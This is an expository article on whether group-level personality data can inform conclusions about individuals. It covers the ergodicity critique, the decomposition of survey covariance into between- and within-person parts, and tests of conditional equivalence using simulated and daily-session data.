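# Can group-level personality data inform us about individuals? Defenses against the ergodicity critique

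## What ergodicity means and why its absence is held against group data

Personality psychology studies lasting differences between people in how they think, feel and behave. Researchers usually give a questionnaire once to each of many people and calculate which answers go together. The results describe a population, such as when people who score high on one trait tend to score somewhat higher than others on a second. But clinicians, teachers and employers mostly want to know about one person. Voelkle and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a unified framework*, describe the same gap across the behavioral sciences, where the vast majority of research analyzes differences between people while much of applied psychology deals with variation within a single person.

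Psychologists have worried about this gap at least since the 1950s. Since 2004, much of the debate has been about ergodicity, a concept the psychometrician Peter Molenaar brought into psychology from thermodynamics. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one member of a group for a long time gives the same statistics as looking at all its members at one moment. In what is known as the ergodicity critique, Molenaar argued that psychological processes are almost never ergodic, and that results about groups therefore do not apply to the people in them.

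### Two correlations that can disagree

A between-person correlation measures how two characteristics go together across different people, usually with each person measured once. A within-person correlation measures how they go together across occasions in one person. Typing is the standard example, and Boker and Martin (2018) work through it with simulated data in *A Conversation between Theory, Methods, and Data*. When 100 typists each type a passage once, the faster typists are also more accurate. When four typists each repeat the task ten times in a day, the relation reverses, and each person makes more mistakes when typing faster.

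The two results are compatible. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, attribute the group pattern to a third variable, typing ability, since better typists are both faster and more accurate. Ability hardly varies within one typist over a single day, so the pattern at that level reflects the errors caused by hurrying.

A survey that measures everyone once mixes the two relations because, as Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025) explain in *Ecological fallacy*, its variation combines stable differences between people with each person's own ups and downs. In an invented example, typists' usual speeds have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 words a minute, their usual error rates have one of 2 percentage points, and the two have a correlation of −0.8. Each typist also varies from one occasion to the next, with standard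 deviations of 5 words a minute in speed and 1 percentage point in errors, and a correlation of +0.6 that is the same for everybody. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so the differences between typists contribute −16 and the variation within them +3. The survey's covariance is the sum, −13, which gives a correlation of about −0.52.

Every typist in this population makes more errors when typing faster, but the survey links faster typing to fewer errors. The survey gives only the total, −13, which could also come from a between-person part of −10 and a within-person part of −3. The researcher could not tell from the data which population was the real one. Reading the group figure as a fact about each member is called the ecological fallacy.

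### Homogeneity and stationarity

Picture a spreadsheet with 100 rows for people and 100 columns for days, with each cell holding one person's minutes of physical activity on one day; the image comes from *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity*. Averaging down a column gives the mean across people on one day. Averaging along a row gives one person's mean over time. In an ergodic process the two averages agree, and so do the spreads and, with several variables, the correlations. (Strictly, they agree in the limit, with unlimited people and unlimited days.)

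Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, gives two conditions that a normally distributed process must meet to be ergodic. One is stationarity, which concerns a single person over time. The person's mean must stay constant, there must be no cycles, and how strongly two measurements are related may depend only on the time between them. A weekly rhythm in someone's mood would violate this condition, and so would learning. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, use the example of frustration in a mathematics class, which probably falls as students master the technique. They add that hardly any psychological process is stationary over a whole life, though some may come close over a few weeks.

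The other condition is homogeneity, which requires the same statistical model, with the same values, to hold for every person. Those values include each person's mean. The invented typists above are stationary and share one within-person correlation, but they fail the condition only because their usual speeds and error rates differ. In Hamaker and Schuurman's example, everyone becomes less anxious after a drink, by the same amount, but people who drink more are more anxious than people who drink less.

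For personality, homogeneity fails almost by definition, because a trait is a stable difference between people. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, point out that ergodicity cannot hold wherever stable differences exist. If intelligence were ergodic and 20% of people scored above 115 on an IQ test, then each person would have to score above 115 on 20% of occasions, which nobody believes. They conclude that researchers should normally assume that ergodicity does not hold. Defenders of group data have little reason to dispute this, but they disagree with critics about what follows from it.

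### Molenaar's argument

The argument of Molenaar's 2004 paper, which he called a manifesto, has three steps:

1. An analysis of differences between people yields the same results as an analysis of one person's variation over time only if the process is both homogeneous and stationary.
2. People differ from one another in their psychological processes, and those processes change.
3. Therefore no one can assume that a structure found in group data holds in any one person.

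Molenaar bases the first step of his argument on a theorem in ergodic theory that the mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931. The theorem covers all measurable processes, so a psychologist cannot exempt personality by arguing that minds are unlike gases. Still, the "only if" is a strong claim, and much of the later debate is about how to interpret it.

The second step is empirical and well supported. Learning, development and adaptation all involve growth or decline, which rules out stationarity. People also differ in more than their averages. In a study by Schmitz and Skinner, described by Hamaker and Schuurman, some schoolchildren put in more effort after feeling in control of their work, while others relaxed and put in less. According to *Idiographic Traits*, an article on modeling personality one person at a time, people have unique personality structures, which are consistent over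 time in only some people.

Accounts differ on how much the third step rules out. Molenaar's 2004 text concluded that psychology lacked "the scientific study of the individual" and called for analyses of single persons over many occasions. His 2015 restatement goes further, claiming that where either condition fails, there is no lawful relation between the structure of differences across people and the structure of variation within them. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues argue more carefully that group structure supplies no evidence at all about the structure in an individual, but that the two may still agree, and only research on the case in hand can establish whether they do. The argument supports this more careful version, because when a condition fails, the two structures are no longer guaranteed to match but still might.

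### What a personality factor is

In personality research, the "structure" at issue is usually a set of factors, such as agreeableness. A short questionnaire described in *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics* measures agreeableness by asking people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well "sympathetic, warm" and "critical, quarrelsome" describe them, with the second rating reverse-scored. Answers to such items correlate across people, and those who call themselves warm tend to deny being quarrelsome. Factor analysis, the statistical technique behind most personality models, explains these correlations by assuming that one unobserved quantity, here called agreeableness, underlies the answers. In the simplest version, a person's answer to an item equals the item's average, plus the person's level on the factor multiplied by the item's factor loading,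 plus random error. The loading expresses how strongly the item reflects the factor.

When researchers apply the technique repeatedly to large sets of items, it tends to produce five factors, known as the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability (or neuroticism, its reverse). Researchers found them in answers that many people gave at one time, so the finding is about how people differ. People can easily slide from there into claims about what goes on inside a person. Hamaker and Hoekstra quote McCrae and John, two leading proponents of the model, who wrote in 1992 that changes within an individual "seem to be mirrored by interindividual differences". Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues object that some group statistics have no meaning for a single case. If genes account for 80% of the differences in height across a population, it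 does not follow that someone two meters tall owes 1.60 meters to genes, because the percentage describes variation between people.

The same chapter reviews simulations showing that a group model can fit well yet reveal little about individuals. In 1997 Molenaar, Huizenga and Nesselroade simulated people whose behavior over time followed different factor models, with one to four factors and different loadings for each person. A single-factor model was enough to fit the differences between these people. In a later simulation, Molenaar compared the factor scores that the group model assigned to each subject with the scores from that subject's own series and found low correlations, a few of them negative. Conversely, Hamaker and colleagues showed in 2007 that even if everyone's variation over time follows the same one-factor model, the structure across people can be arbitrarily complex, because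 it also depends on the pattern of differences in people's averages.

Simulations show what is possible, but the evidence from real people is thinner and mostly supports Molenaar. Hamaker, Dolan and Molenaar analyzed daily answers to a five-factor questionnaire separately for each person. They found fewer than five factors in most people, and the content of the factors also differed from person to person. Molenaar and Campbell (2009), in *The New Person-Specific Paradigm in Psychology*, also analyzed individuals one at a time and found two, three or four factors, depending on the person, according to Lundh (2023) in *Person, Population, Mechanism*. The evidence for the Big Five is not purely between-person, though, because *Psychometric Evaluation of a Big Five Personality State Scale* reports that five factors fitted daily data from 1,041 people both between and within persons. But this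 kind of within-person model pools the daily fluctuations of many people, and a structure that fits the pooled data need not fit each person.

People also vary in how strongly they express a trait from one moment to the next. Psychologists call this momentary expression a state. It has the same content as the trait but covers a short period, such as how warm someone was in the last half hour. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* reports that, over six days of repeated measurements, 26% of the variance in agreeableness was between people. The other 74% was within people, though this figure includes random error from the short questionnaire. A single measurement therefore reflects both a person's passing state and their lasting position on the trait, and *Can the Big Five Explain Both Interindividual Differences and Intraindividual Changes* describes the factors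 in one-time data as a weighted blend of between-person and within-person structure.

### Three inferences from group data

Whether this matters depends on what someone wants to learn about the individual. Boker and Martin illustrate the point with a policy maker, a clinician and an educator who each ask a different question about typing. Much of the quarrel over ergodicity comes from treating three kinds of inference as one.

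Estimation means guessing a person's usual standing on one trait from their standing on another. Suppose conscientiousness and agreeableness correlate at 0.3 across people, and we know only that someone scores one standard deviation above average on conscientiousness. Our best guess is that they are 0.3 standard deviations above average on agreeableness. If both traits are normally distributed, they have about a 62% chance of being above average on agreeableness, compared with 50% for someone we know nothing about. This inference is weak but legitimate, and the between-person correlation is the right statistic for it. Similarly, someone guessing a stranger's error rate should expect fewer errors from a fast typist.

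The estimate concerns only rank. Moeller (2022), in *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science*, gives the example of harmonious and obsessive passion for an activity, which correlate positively although most people say they don't have the obsessive kind. Someone high in harmonious passion will probably score above others on the obsessive scale but may still reject every item on it.

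Description means stating how one person's states vary together over time, such as whether this person is less warm on anxious days or whether this typist makes more mistakes when rushing. Only a within-person correlation can show this. The between-person correlation may have the wrong size or the wrong sign, as it does for typing.

Forecasting means predicting how a change in one trait would affect another. Taller people may walk faster, but Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues point out that surgery to increase someone's height would not therefore make them walk faster. A within-person correlation is not enough for such a prediction either. Boker and Martin give the example of a typist who trains for 100 days and becomes both faster and more accurate, even though speed and accuracy trade off over any ten consecutive sessions. Raising this typist's speed would therefore increase errors if the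 typist hurried but reduce them if the speed came from practice. Ergodicity would not solve this problem, because a correlation that was identical between people and within a person could still come from a third factor, such as tiredness, that affects both variables.

The critique affects description most. Description requires the step from variation across people to variation within one person, which Molenaar's argument rules out, and the available comparisons suggest that this step often goes wrong. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus found clear differences between the two kinds of correlation in six samples. The critique also weakens forecasts that rely on a group correlation, but forecasting would need causal evidence even if ergodicity held. Group data can sometimes supply such evidence. Borsboom and Haslbeck note that the case that smoking causes cancer rests largely on comparisons between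 people. Estimation is almost unaffected, although the psychologist James Lamiell takes the stronger position that we can learn nothing about anyone from group data.

Few defenders of group data claim that people are ergodic. Some reply that ergodicity guarantees agreement between group-level and individual-level results, but that the two can also agree without it. Voelkle and colleagues look for conditional equivalence, meaning that the two levels agree once a model accounts for known sources of difference such as trends and subgroups. Others claim only equal measurement, meaning that questionnaire items relate to the underlying trait in the same way in everyone, even where people's dynamics differ. Others argue that limited data exaggerate the differences among individuals, because each person's estimate contains chance error. Another approach uses the group's value as a starting estimate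 for one person and revises it as that person's data come in. Some researchers turn from correlations to randomized experiments, which measure the average effect of an intervention over a population.

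## Why ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary

Much of the ergodicity critique depends on the claim that group findings generalize to a person only if the process is ergodic. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus concluded this in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (2018), and the processes in their six samples were not ergodic. Adolf and Fried responded in a 2019 letter to the same journal, the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, titled *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*. They agreed that ergodicity is the exception in psychological data, but argued that it is sufficient, not necessary, for group and individual results to agree.

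Adolf and Fried open with the example of a clinical trial. When a drug beats a placebo across a group of patients, doctors prescribe it to individuals, although nobody thinks that patients are interchangeable. Adolf and Fried argue that whether this step is defensible depends on how far, and in what way, the process departs from ergodicity. They describe a continuum between ergodic and nonergodic processes, along which the group and individual levels may partly agree. They argue that the levels always agree once researchers control for whatever makes people differ or change. Researchers can do this with statistical models or through study design, such as by assigning treatments at random.

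Adolf and Fried caution that how many sources of difference researchers must control for, and whether the result is still meaningful afterwards, depends on the phenomenon, the population and the time span. An inference that holds only for retired women on weekdays, after researchers remove a trend, may be correct but of little use.

The letter also faults the 2018 study for looking mainly at differences between people. Instability over time is a separate problem that can mislead even someone studying a single person. Adolf and Fried give the example of data that mix changes within a day with changes from one day to the next. Suppose that on a typical day a man's stress and energy rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.3, but that his stressful days tend to be his low-energy days, with a correlation of −0.5 between the daily averages. If both kinds of variation are equally large,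 the correlation in his pooled data is −0.1, which describes neither pattern.

Medaglia, Jeronimus and Fisher replied in the same journal with *Conditional equivalence and imperatives for person-level science*. The title combines the letter's own term, "conditional equivalence", with a call for research on single persons. The two positions are closer than the exchange might suggest, because the 2018 paper had already urged researchers to test explicitly whether processes at the two levels are equivalent. Such tests would have little purpose if nonergodicity settled the question in every case.

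### Full equivalence and single inferences

Adolf and Fried cite Voelkle and colleagues in support of their thesis, but Voelkle and colleagues write that homogeneity and stationarity are each necessary for equivalence, which looks like the opposite view.

The two claims concern different things. Voelkle and colleagues define unconditional equivalence, which requires every mean, variance and covariance across people on any occasion to equal the corresponding value over time in any person. For five traits, that makes 20 numbers (five means, five variances and ten covariances) that must match for every pairing of a person with an occasion. One unusually cheerful person or one unusual day is enough to break this equivalence, so it does require both conditions.

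Adolf and Fried write about inferences, and hardly any inference uses all 20 numbers. Someone who wants to know whether a person's warmth falls as their anxiety rises needs one covariance and two variances. It doesn't matter whether the person is usually warmer than the neighbors. Voelkle and colleagues themselves say that it may still be possible to learn about one level from the other when full equivalence fails.

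Some inferences need the between-person relation. *The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional and Time-series Data* (Epskamp, Waldorp and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of heart rate. A person's heart beats faster than usual during exercise, but people who exercise a lot have a lower heart rate on average. To predict the effect of running for a bus, we need the within-person relation. To guess how a year of regular training would change someone's average heart rate, Epskamp and colleagues would start from the differences between people, because a short series of measurements shows only how a person varies around their current average. They treat these differences as a source of hypotheses to test in experiments or longer studies. This caution is right, since people with healthy hearts may be more likely to take up running.

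### What a one-time survey contains

The covariance in the invented typing survey was the sum of a between-person part and a within-person part. A short derivation shows when this holds in general. Suppose researchers ask many people, once each, how warm and how calm they feel. Each warmth score is the sum of two parts, the person's long-run mean M (measured from the population average) and that day's deviation D. Each calmness score is likewise N + E. The covariance between warmth and calmness is the average, over people and occasions, of the product

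(M + D) × (N + E) = MN + ME + DN + DE.

For any one person M never changes, and E averages zero over time because it is a deviation from that person's own mean. So ME averages zero, and by the same reasoning so does DN. The other two terms remain:

covariance in a one-time survey = covariance of people's long-run means + average within-person covariance.

Duan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Positive-Definite Estimation for Covariance Matrices with Repeated Measurements*, give the same result for any number of variables. They also cover scores averaged over n occasions per person. Daily deviations partly cancel in an average, so the within-person term shrinks to 1/n of its size, while the term for long-run means stays the same. The derivation requires every person to have a stable long-run mean, and the division by n also requires independent occasions. People's deviations must also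 be unrelated to one another. If a heat wave made everybody irritable on the day of the survey, all the scores would shift together, and the differences between people would not reflect it.

Suppose that people's long-run means and each person's daily deviations all have a standard deviation of 1, and that the long-run means of warmth and calmness correlate at 0.6. If the daily deviations are uncorrelated within each person, the survey's covariance is 0.6 + 0 = 0.6. Each variable has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so the survey's correlation is 0.6 / 2 = 0.30. If researchers average nine occasions per person, the variance falls to 1 + 1/9, or about 1.11, and the correlation rises to 0.54. The table gives the same calculation for two other within-person correlations.

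| Correlation of long-run means | Within-person correlation | One-time survey | Average of nine occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Averaging more measurements per person brings the group correlation closer to 0.6, the correlation of the long-run means. This gives a better estimate of how people differ, but in the first two populations it also makes the correlation a worse description of how any one person varies over time.

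The averaged figure also still misestimates the differences between people. Duan and colleagues prove that this error remains even with an unlimited number of people, as long as each contributes only a limited number of occasions. They correct it by estimating the within-person part from the repeated measurements and subtracting it. In the first population, subtracting 1/9 from the variance restores the correlation to exactly 0.6. This correction works only if at least some people answer more than once.

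### A correlation that transfers without ergodicity

In the last row of the table, the correlation is 0.6 in the survey, the long-run means and the daily states. People in this population differ in their means, so homogeneity fails and the process is not ergodic. But if everyone has the same within-person correlation, the survey's correlation still describes each person correctly. The survey's slope also applies to each person, so someone who feels one point calmer than usual will on average feel 0.6 points warmer than usual.

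Other survey results do not carry over to the individual. The survey's average is not this person's average. Its standard deviation is about 1.41, while each person's own is 1, so someone who read the survey's spread as one person's normal range would overstate that range by about 40%. Even within one dataset, then, group data can inform us about an individual on some questions and not on others.

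The example also shows a weakness in treating ergodicity as a continuum. In all three rows, people's long-run means differ by the same amount and everyone is equally stable over time, but the correlation transfers in only one row. A single scale from ergodic to nonergodic hides this, because a process can be far from ergodic in its means and still support an inference about correlations.

Even the 0.6 in the last row might not describe anyone. If half the population had a within-person correlation of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, the average and the survey's correlation would both still be 0.6. *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation* (Hamaker, 2024) describes a related problem. The within-person correlation in the decomposition can differ from the average of people's own correlations, because people who fluctuate more count for more in it. Suppose half the population has daily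 standard deviations of 2 and a correlation of 0.6, while the other half has standard deviations of 0.5 and a correlation of −0.6. People's own correlations average zero, but the average covariance is 1.125 and the average variance is 2.125, which gives a within-person correlation of 0.53.

Hamaker also points out that the survey's correlation is a weighted sum of the between-person and within-person correlations, not a weighted average. The weights can add up to less than 1, so the result need not lie between the two correlations. Suppose one variable is mostly stable, with 90% of its variance between people, and the other mostly reflects passing mood, with 10% between people. If the correlation is 0.6 at both levels, each level contributes only 0.18 and the survey's correlation is 0.36, which is wrong for both levels even though they agree. The table avoids this because its two variables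 have the same share of their variance between people.

### How far a survey can narrow the possibilities

Because a survey gives only the total of between-person and within-person covariation, Epskamp and colleagues call it an unidentified blend. The 2025 article *Statistics is not measurement* goes further, arguing that variations between individuals are "uninformative" about variations within them. That is fair for people's long-run means, which put no mathematical limit on how anyone's states vary. But a one-time survey also records some of the daily variation.

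The survey can therefore rule out some within-person correlations, as long as researchers know roughly how the variance divides between and within people. Suppose a survey of momentary feelings finds a correlation of 0.3, and 26% of the variance in each variable is between people, as in the six-day study of agreeableness described earlier. The survey's correlation is then 0.26 times the between-person correlation plus 0.74 times the within-person one. Because the between-person correlation must lie between −1 and 1, the within-person correlation must lie between about 0.05 and 0.76. It is therefore positive, at least for the population as a whole.

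But this does little for the usual personality questionnaire, which asks what people are generally like. Epskamp and colleagues suggest reading such surveys as mainly about differences between people, because the wording aims at stable characteristics. Suppose 80% of the variance in the answers is between people. A survey correlation of 0.3 is then compatible with every within-person correlation from −1 to 1. The better a questionnaire captures a lasting trait, the less it reveals about how a person's states move together. (Epskamp and colleagues also cite evidence that how people feel at the moment influences their answers to questions about how they feel in general, so real questionnaires fall somewhere between the two cases.)

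### The argument from independence

In *What ergodicity means for you*, Hunter, Fisher and Geier (2024) defend the ergodicity critique against the common arguments for disregarding it. They simulate several cases in which within-person processes are independent of between-person differences, and support the simulations with mathematical results. They also discuss how plausible it is that social and behavioral processes are generally ergodic.

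The decomposition shows how such independence can arise, because the covariance of long-run means and the average within-person covariance are separate terms, and neither determines the other. If the means correlate at 0.6 and all standard deviations are 1, the within-person correlation can still be anything from −1 to 1, and the survey correlation can be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.80. Knowing only how people's usual levels correlate therefore gives no mathematical grounds for a conclusion about how one person's states vary together from day to day.

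If a between-person correlation of 0.6 is compatible with any within-person correlation, we cannot assume by default that the two levels agree. But Adolf and Fried claim only that the levels can agree without ergodicity, which remains possible because the within-person correlation could also be 0.6.

The mathematical independence of between-person and within-person correlations also doesn't rule out causes that link them in real people. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* (2020) gives height and weight as an example. Taller people tend to be heavier, and a child who grows taller also gains weight, so the correlation is positive both between people and within the child. Yet both conditions for ergodicity fail, because children differ in average height and their height changes over time. The direction of the correlation carries over because a bigger body explains both patterns. This applies only to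 children, since an adult's height stays the same and so has essentially no within-person correlation with weight.

The same article describes a situation that works against transfer, in which two performances draw on one resource. People with more of the resource will tend to do better at both, so the correlation between people is positive. But if each person's supply is limited, spending more on one task leaves less for the other, and the correlation within a person may well be negative. For example, someone with many free evenings can both exercise and cook more than a busy neighbor, but on any given evening, an hour spent exercising leaves an hour less for cooking.

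There is a further reason to expect personality to vary differently within people than between them. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020), a study in which participants did cognitive tasks daily for about half a year, explains the difference by proposing that day-to-day variation reflects short-term processes fairly directly, while differences between people accumulate over many years of development. Personality traits also build up over years, so whatever makes some adults more conscientious than others need not be what makes one adult more conscientious on Tuesday than on Monday.

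### What the possibility of transfer is worth

A group correlation may hold in an individual even without ergodicity, but that leaves open how often it does, which could be in 1% of cases or 99%. The possibility alone doesn't help a clinician with a patient, because any other within-person correlation is also possible. The clinician needs evidence about how often group and within-person correlations agree for the kind of variables in question.

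Some of that evidence is discouraging. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed brain imaging and behavior in over 4,000 people and found that the associations between the two reversed between the group and individual levels. Lundh recounts that in the 2018 samples, fear and avoidance correlated only positively across people, as one would expect. Within people, the correlations varied much more. One subgroup had no correlation, and a small number of people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

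Even an average taken from within-person data can be a poor guide to the individual. *When Average Isn't Good Enough* (2024) reports how psychological processes and symptoms went together from week to week in a clinical sample. On average, more of one process, "steady self," went with slightly fewer symptoms (a slope of −0.12). But the slope was −0.37 at the 10th percentile of participants and +0.28 at the 90th, so for at least one participant in ten, more steady self went with clearly worse symptoms. Some of this spread will be chance error in the individual estimates, although the differences between participants were statistically significant.

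Epskamp and colleagues' reanalysis of two personality datasets is more encouraging and more relevant here. Eighty-eight people answered short questionnaires several times a day, giving 3,516 observations of items for neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness, plus a question about exercise. The researchers built separate networks for links between people's averages, links between states at the same moment, and predictive links from one measurement to the next. Items for the same trait tended to cluster in all three networks, but the links between particular items were less consistent. People who exercised more on average also felt more adventurous on average, but this link was much weaker in the same-moment network and absent from the predictive one.

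So the items grouped into the same broad traits within people as between them, but a finer detail differed. This is partial equivalence in Adolf and Fried's sense. However, the within-person networks describe the average participant, and people differed considerably in some of the links, most of all the one between exercising and feeling energetic.

To find out whether a group correlation holds in a particular person, a researcher needs repeated measurements of that person, and can then describe that person without the group correlation. Checking whether group correlations transfer to individuals therefore saves work only when researchers check some people and apply the conclusion to others who have not been measured repeatedly.

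That can be a reasonable step, and how safe it is depends on how much the people in the check differ from one another. Suppose the within-person correlation between two states averages 0.3 in a sample that resembles the new person. If people's true correlations are roughly normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the new person's correlation is almost certainly positive. If the standard deviation is 0.3, about one person in six has a negative correlation. The inference depends on the spread in the one quantity it uses, not on whether the process is ergodic, and a one-time survey contains no information about that spread.

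Psychologists seldom carry out such checks. Speelman, Parker and colleagues searched three highly cited journals, in clinical, educational and cognitive psychology, for statements that assumed ergodicity without checking it, and found the error in the vast majority of what they examined. Adolf and Fried's letter removes one reason to think a check must fail, but it doesn't defend skipping the check. Anyone who wants to apply a group result to an individual still has to show that it holds for that person.

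## Modelling the sources of difference: conditional equivalence

When a group result does not fit a person, there is usually a reason, and researchers can sometimes measure it. Voelkle and colleagues base their test of conditional equivalence on this idea. They look for what makes the between-person and within-person structures differ, then include those causes in the model.

They illustrate this with a measure of anxiety based on three signs, which are how nervous a person reports feeling, how much they tremble and how much they sweat. One factor, anxiety, underlies all three, with loadings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8. If the same model holds at both levels, anxious people tremble more than calm people, and any one person trembles more on an anxious day than on a calm one.

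A group's model of anxiety does not match a patient with Parkinson's disease who trembles whether or not he is anxious, because his loading for trembling is 0. In hot weather, sweating indicates little about anxiety for anybody, so a survey from July may not match a person whom researchers followed through the winter. The sexes may also differ. If anxiety has a variance of 0.5 among women and 1.5 among men, an evenly mixed sample has an average variance of 1.0, which is wrong for every member. But a researcher who knows the diagnosis, the weather and the sex of each participant can include them in the model. The patient then gets his own loading for trembling, and the group's values for nervousness and sweating still apply to him.

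### Common and unique parameters

To test for such agreement, a researcher writes one model for the answers of many people on a single day and another for the answers of one person over many days. Some parameters (numbers estimated from the data, such as loadings and variances) are common to both models, and others are unique to one. For example, only the within-person model can include a trend over time, because a single day has no trend. Only the between-person model can include a difference between men and women, because one person's sex generally stays the same.

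The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability of the observed data if those values were true. Voelkle and colleagues add the logarithms of the two likelihoods:

joint log-likelihood = log-likelihood of one day's answers (common and between-only parameters) + log-likelihood of one person's series (common and within-only parameters).

The researcher first removes the person's own answers from that day's sample, so that no answer counts twice. The researcher then maximizes the summed log-likelihood once with the common parameters free to differ between the levels and once with them forced to be equal. Forcing them to be equal always makes the fit a little worse. If the levels truly agree, twice the loss in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each constrained parameter. The simplest anxiety model has seven: three error variances, two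 loadings (the third is fixed at 1), and the mean and variance of anxiety itself. At the 1% level, the researcher rejects equality when twice the loss exceeds about 18.5.

A parameter unique to one level can still affect the other. If everyone's anxiety rises by 0.05 units a day, the average across people will be 2 units higher on day 41 than on day 1, and the researcher has to allow for that rise before comparing the two levels.

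Earlier studies had compared a few individuals with one group structure. This can refute full equivalence but can't show how common mismatches are. Voelkle and colleagues think it matters a great deal whether 10% or 90% of the comparisons agree, so they test every pairing of a person with a day. For 100 people and 80 days, they plot the 8,000 results as a landscape in which the worst mismatches are peaks. An unusual person appears as a ridge across all days, and an unusual day, such as a public holiday, as a ridge across all people. When they simulated people who all followed the same anxiety model every day, 99.61% of the tests found no significant difference, close to the 99% expected at the 1% significance level.

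### Four causes of disagreement

Voelkle and colleagues then spoiled these simulated data in four ways and tried to repair each one.

Autoregression is carry-over from one occasion to the next, such as when an anxious Monday makes an anxious Tuesday more likely. In the simulation, 80% of a person's deviation from average on one day carried over to the next, and each day added a new disturbance with a variance of 0.36. A one-day survey can't capture carry-over. Voelkle and colleagues attribute the resulting mismatches to the small variance of the disturbance, but the person's total variance over time is still 0.36 / (1 − 0.8²) = 1, the same as the variance across people. Carry-over alone therefore doesn't violate ergodicity. It does make the days resemble one another, so 80 of them contain about as much information on a person's average as 9 unrelated days. A test that assumes 80 unrelated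 days will count chance differences as real. The fix is to add carry-over to the within-person model and compare the disturbance's variance with the between-person variance multiplied by (1 − 0.8²).

Pooling subgroups with different variances distorts the between-person structure. The simulated men had a variance of 4 and the women 1, so the mixed sample had a variance of about 2.5. That was 2.5 times too large for the women but only 1.6 times too small for the men, and most of the mismatches were among women. Here the researchers estimated separate between-person models for men and women and compared each person with their own group.

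A linear trend, such as the effect of practice, shifts the averages. The simulated level rose by 0.05 a day, or about 4 units over the study. Each person's average over time was therefore about 2, while the average across people rose from near 0 on the first day to near 4 on the last, so the two agreed only around the middle of the study. The trend also increased each person's variance over time from 1 to about 2.3 but did not change the spread across people on any one day. To remove the trend, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's series and subtracted it.

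Cyclic trends, such as monthly or seasonal rhythms, work in a similar way. The simulated cycle lasted 30 days and moved everyone's level up and down by 0.5. Because everyone's cycle was synchronized, the average across people was too high in some weeks and too low in others, so the mismatches clustered in runs of consecutive days. If people had been at different points in their cycles, a one-day survey would also have contained the cycle's variance, and the levels would have agreed better. Fitting a more flexible smooth curve removed the cycle.

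| Cause | Share of tests without a significant difference, before modelling | After modelling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | |
| Autoregression | 85.2% | 99.2% |
| Subgroups | 62.7% | 98.9% |
| Linear trend | 9.8% | 99.1% |
| Cyclic trend | 85.3% | 98.3% |

The repairs work, but in every case the researchers knew what was wrong with the data because they had introduced the problem themselves. The cyclic case also shows that a repair can pass the test and still be inaccurate. The true error variance of each sign was 0.2, but the estimates after smoothing were about 0.09, because smoothing had removed some of the random error along with the cycle. The test did not detect this because smoothing had changed both levels in the same way.

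### Attentiveness over 100 days

Voelkle and colleagues also used real data from the COGITO study, in which 101 younger and 103 older adults practiced cognitive tasks in about 100 daily sessions. They analyzed only the younger group, aged 20 to 31. At the start of each session, participants rated how attentive, interested and alert they felt on a scale from 0 to 7. The 101 people and 100 sessions gave 10,100 comparisons.

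At first, two of the comparisons showed no significant difference. The test covered nine parameters, including the average rating for each word, so people who usually felt more or less attentive than the others would tend to fail it. When the researchers subtracted each person's own average, 31% of the comparisons passed. Adding carry-over to the within-person model raised the share to 42%, and analyzing men and women separately raised it to 53% for men and 54% for women. Voelkle and colleagues write that this result may be seen as either encouraging or discouraging.

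The evidence for equivalence is probably somewhat weaker than the pass rates suggest. Finding no significant difference does not show that two structures are the same, and small samples miss more differences. Splitting the sample by sex cut each day's comparison group from 100 people to about 50, so the share of passes would probably have risen even if men and women had been identical. The carry-over step has a similar flaw. The software could not link the within-person disturbance to the between-person variance, so the researchers left both free, and from then on the test no longer compared how much attentiveness varied at the two levels.

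Subtracting each person's average matters more for personality research, because it removes the differences in people's long-run means. The "between-person" data then show only how far each participant was above or below their own normal level that day. So about half of the comparisons found no difference between one person's fluctuations and other people's. This doesn't show that attentive people differ from inattentive people in the way that one person's good days differ from their bad days, which someone would need to know to apply a trait structure to an individual.

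Voelkle and colleagues define a trait as the variance unique to the between-person level, and they acknowledge that if a measure contained only trait variance, nothing would be left to compare after removing it. So conditional equivalence can defend the use of group data on passing states, but it offers very little support for using group data from questionnaires about lasting traits.

People also differed widely, which the average does not show. One woman's structure matched the group's on nearly every day, while another's matched on none. For the second woman, the error variances of two of the three words were 2.73 and 1.57, compared with 0.37 and 0.63 for women in general, so her ratings on those two words were much less informative about her attentiveness.

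### Mood and cognitive performance

Two further tests used the same 101 young adults, so they extend the evidence to other characteristics but not to other people. In *Differences in the Between‐Person and Within‐Person Structures of Affect* (2014), Annette Brose and colleagues studied daily mood ratings. Across people, positive and negative mood are independent, so knowing how cheerful someone usually is reveals little about how distressed they usually are. Brose and colleagues found that the structure of mood within individuals reliably differed from this between-person structure. The size of the difference varied from person to person, and people's well-being and stress predicted it.

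They had to drop five of the negative words because participants' ratings of them hardly changed over the 100 sessions. If a person's rating never changes, it cannot correlate with anything within that person, however well it distinguishes between people. The comparison therefore leaves out the items on which the two levels had least in common.

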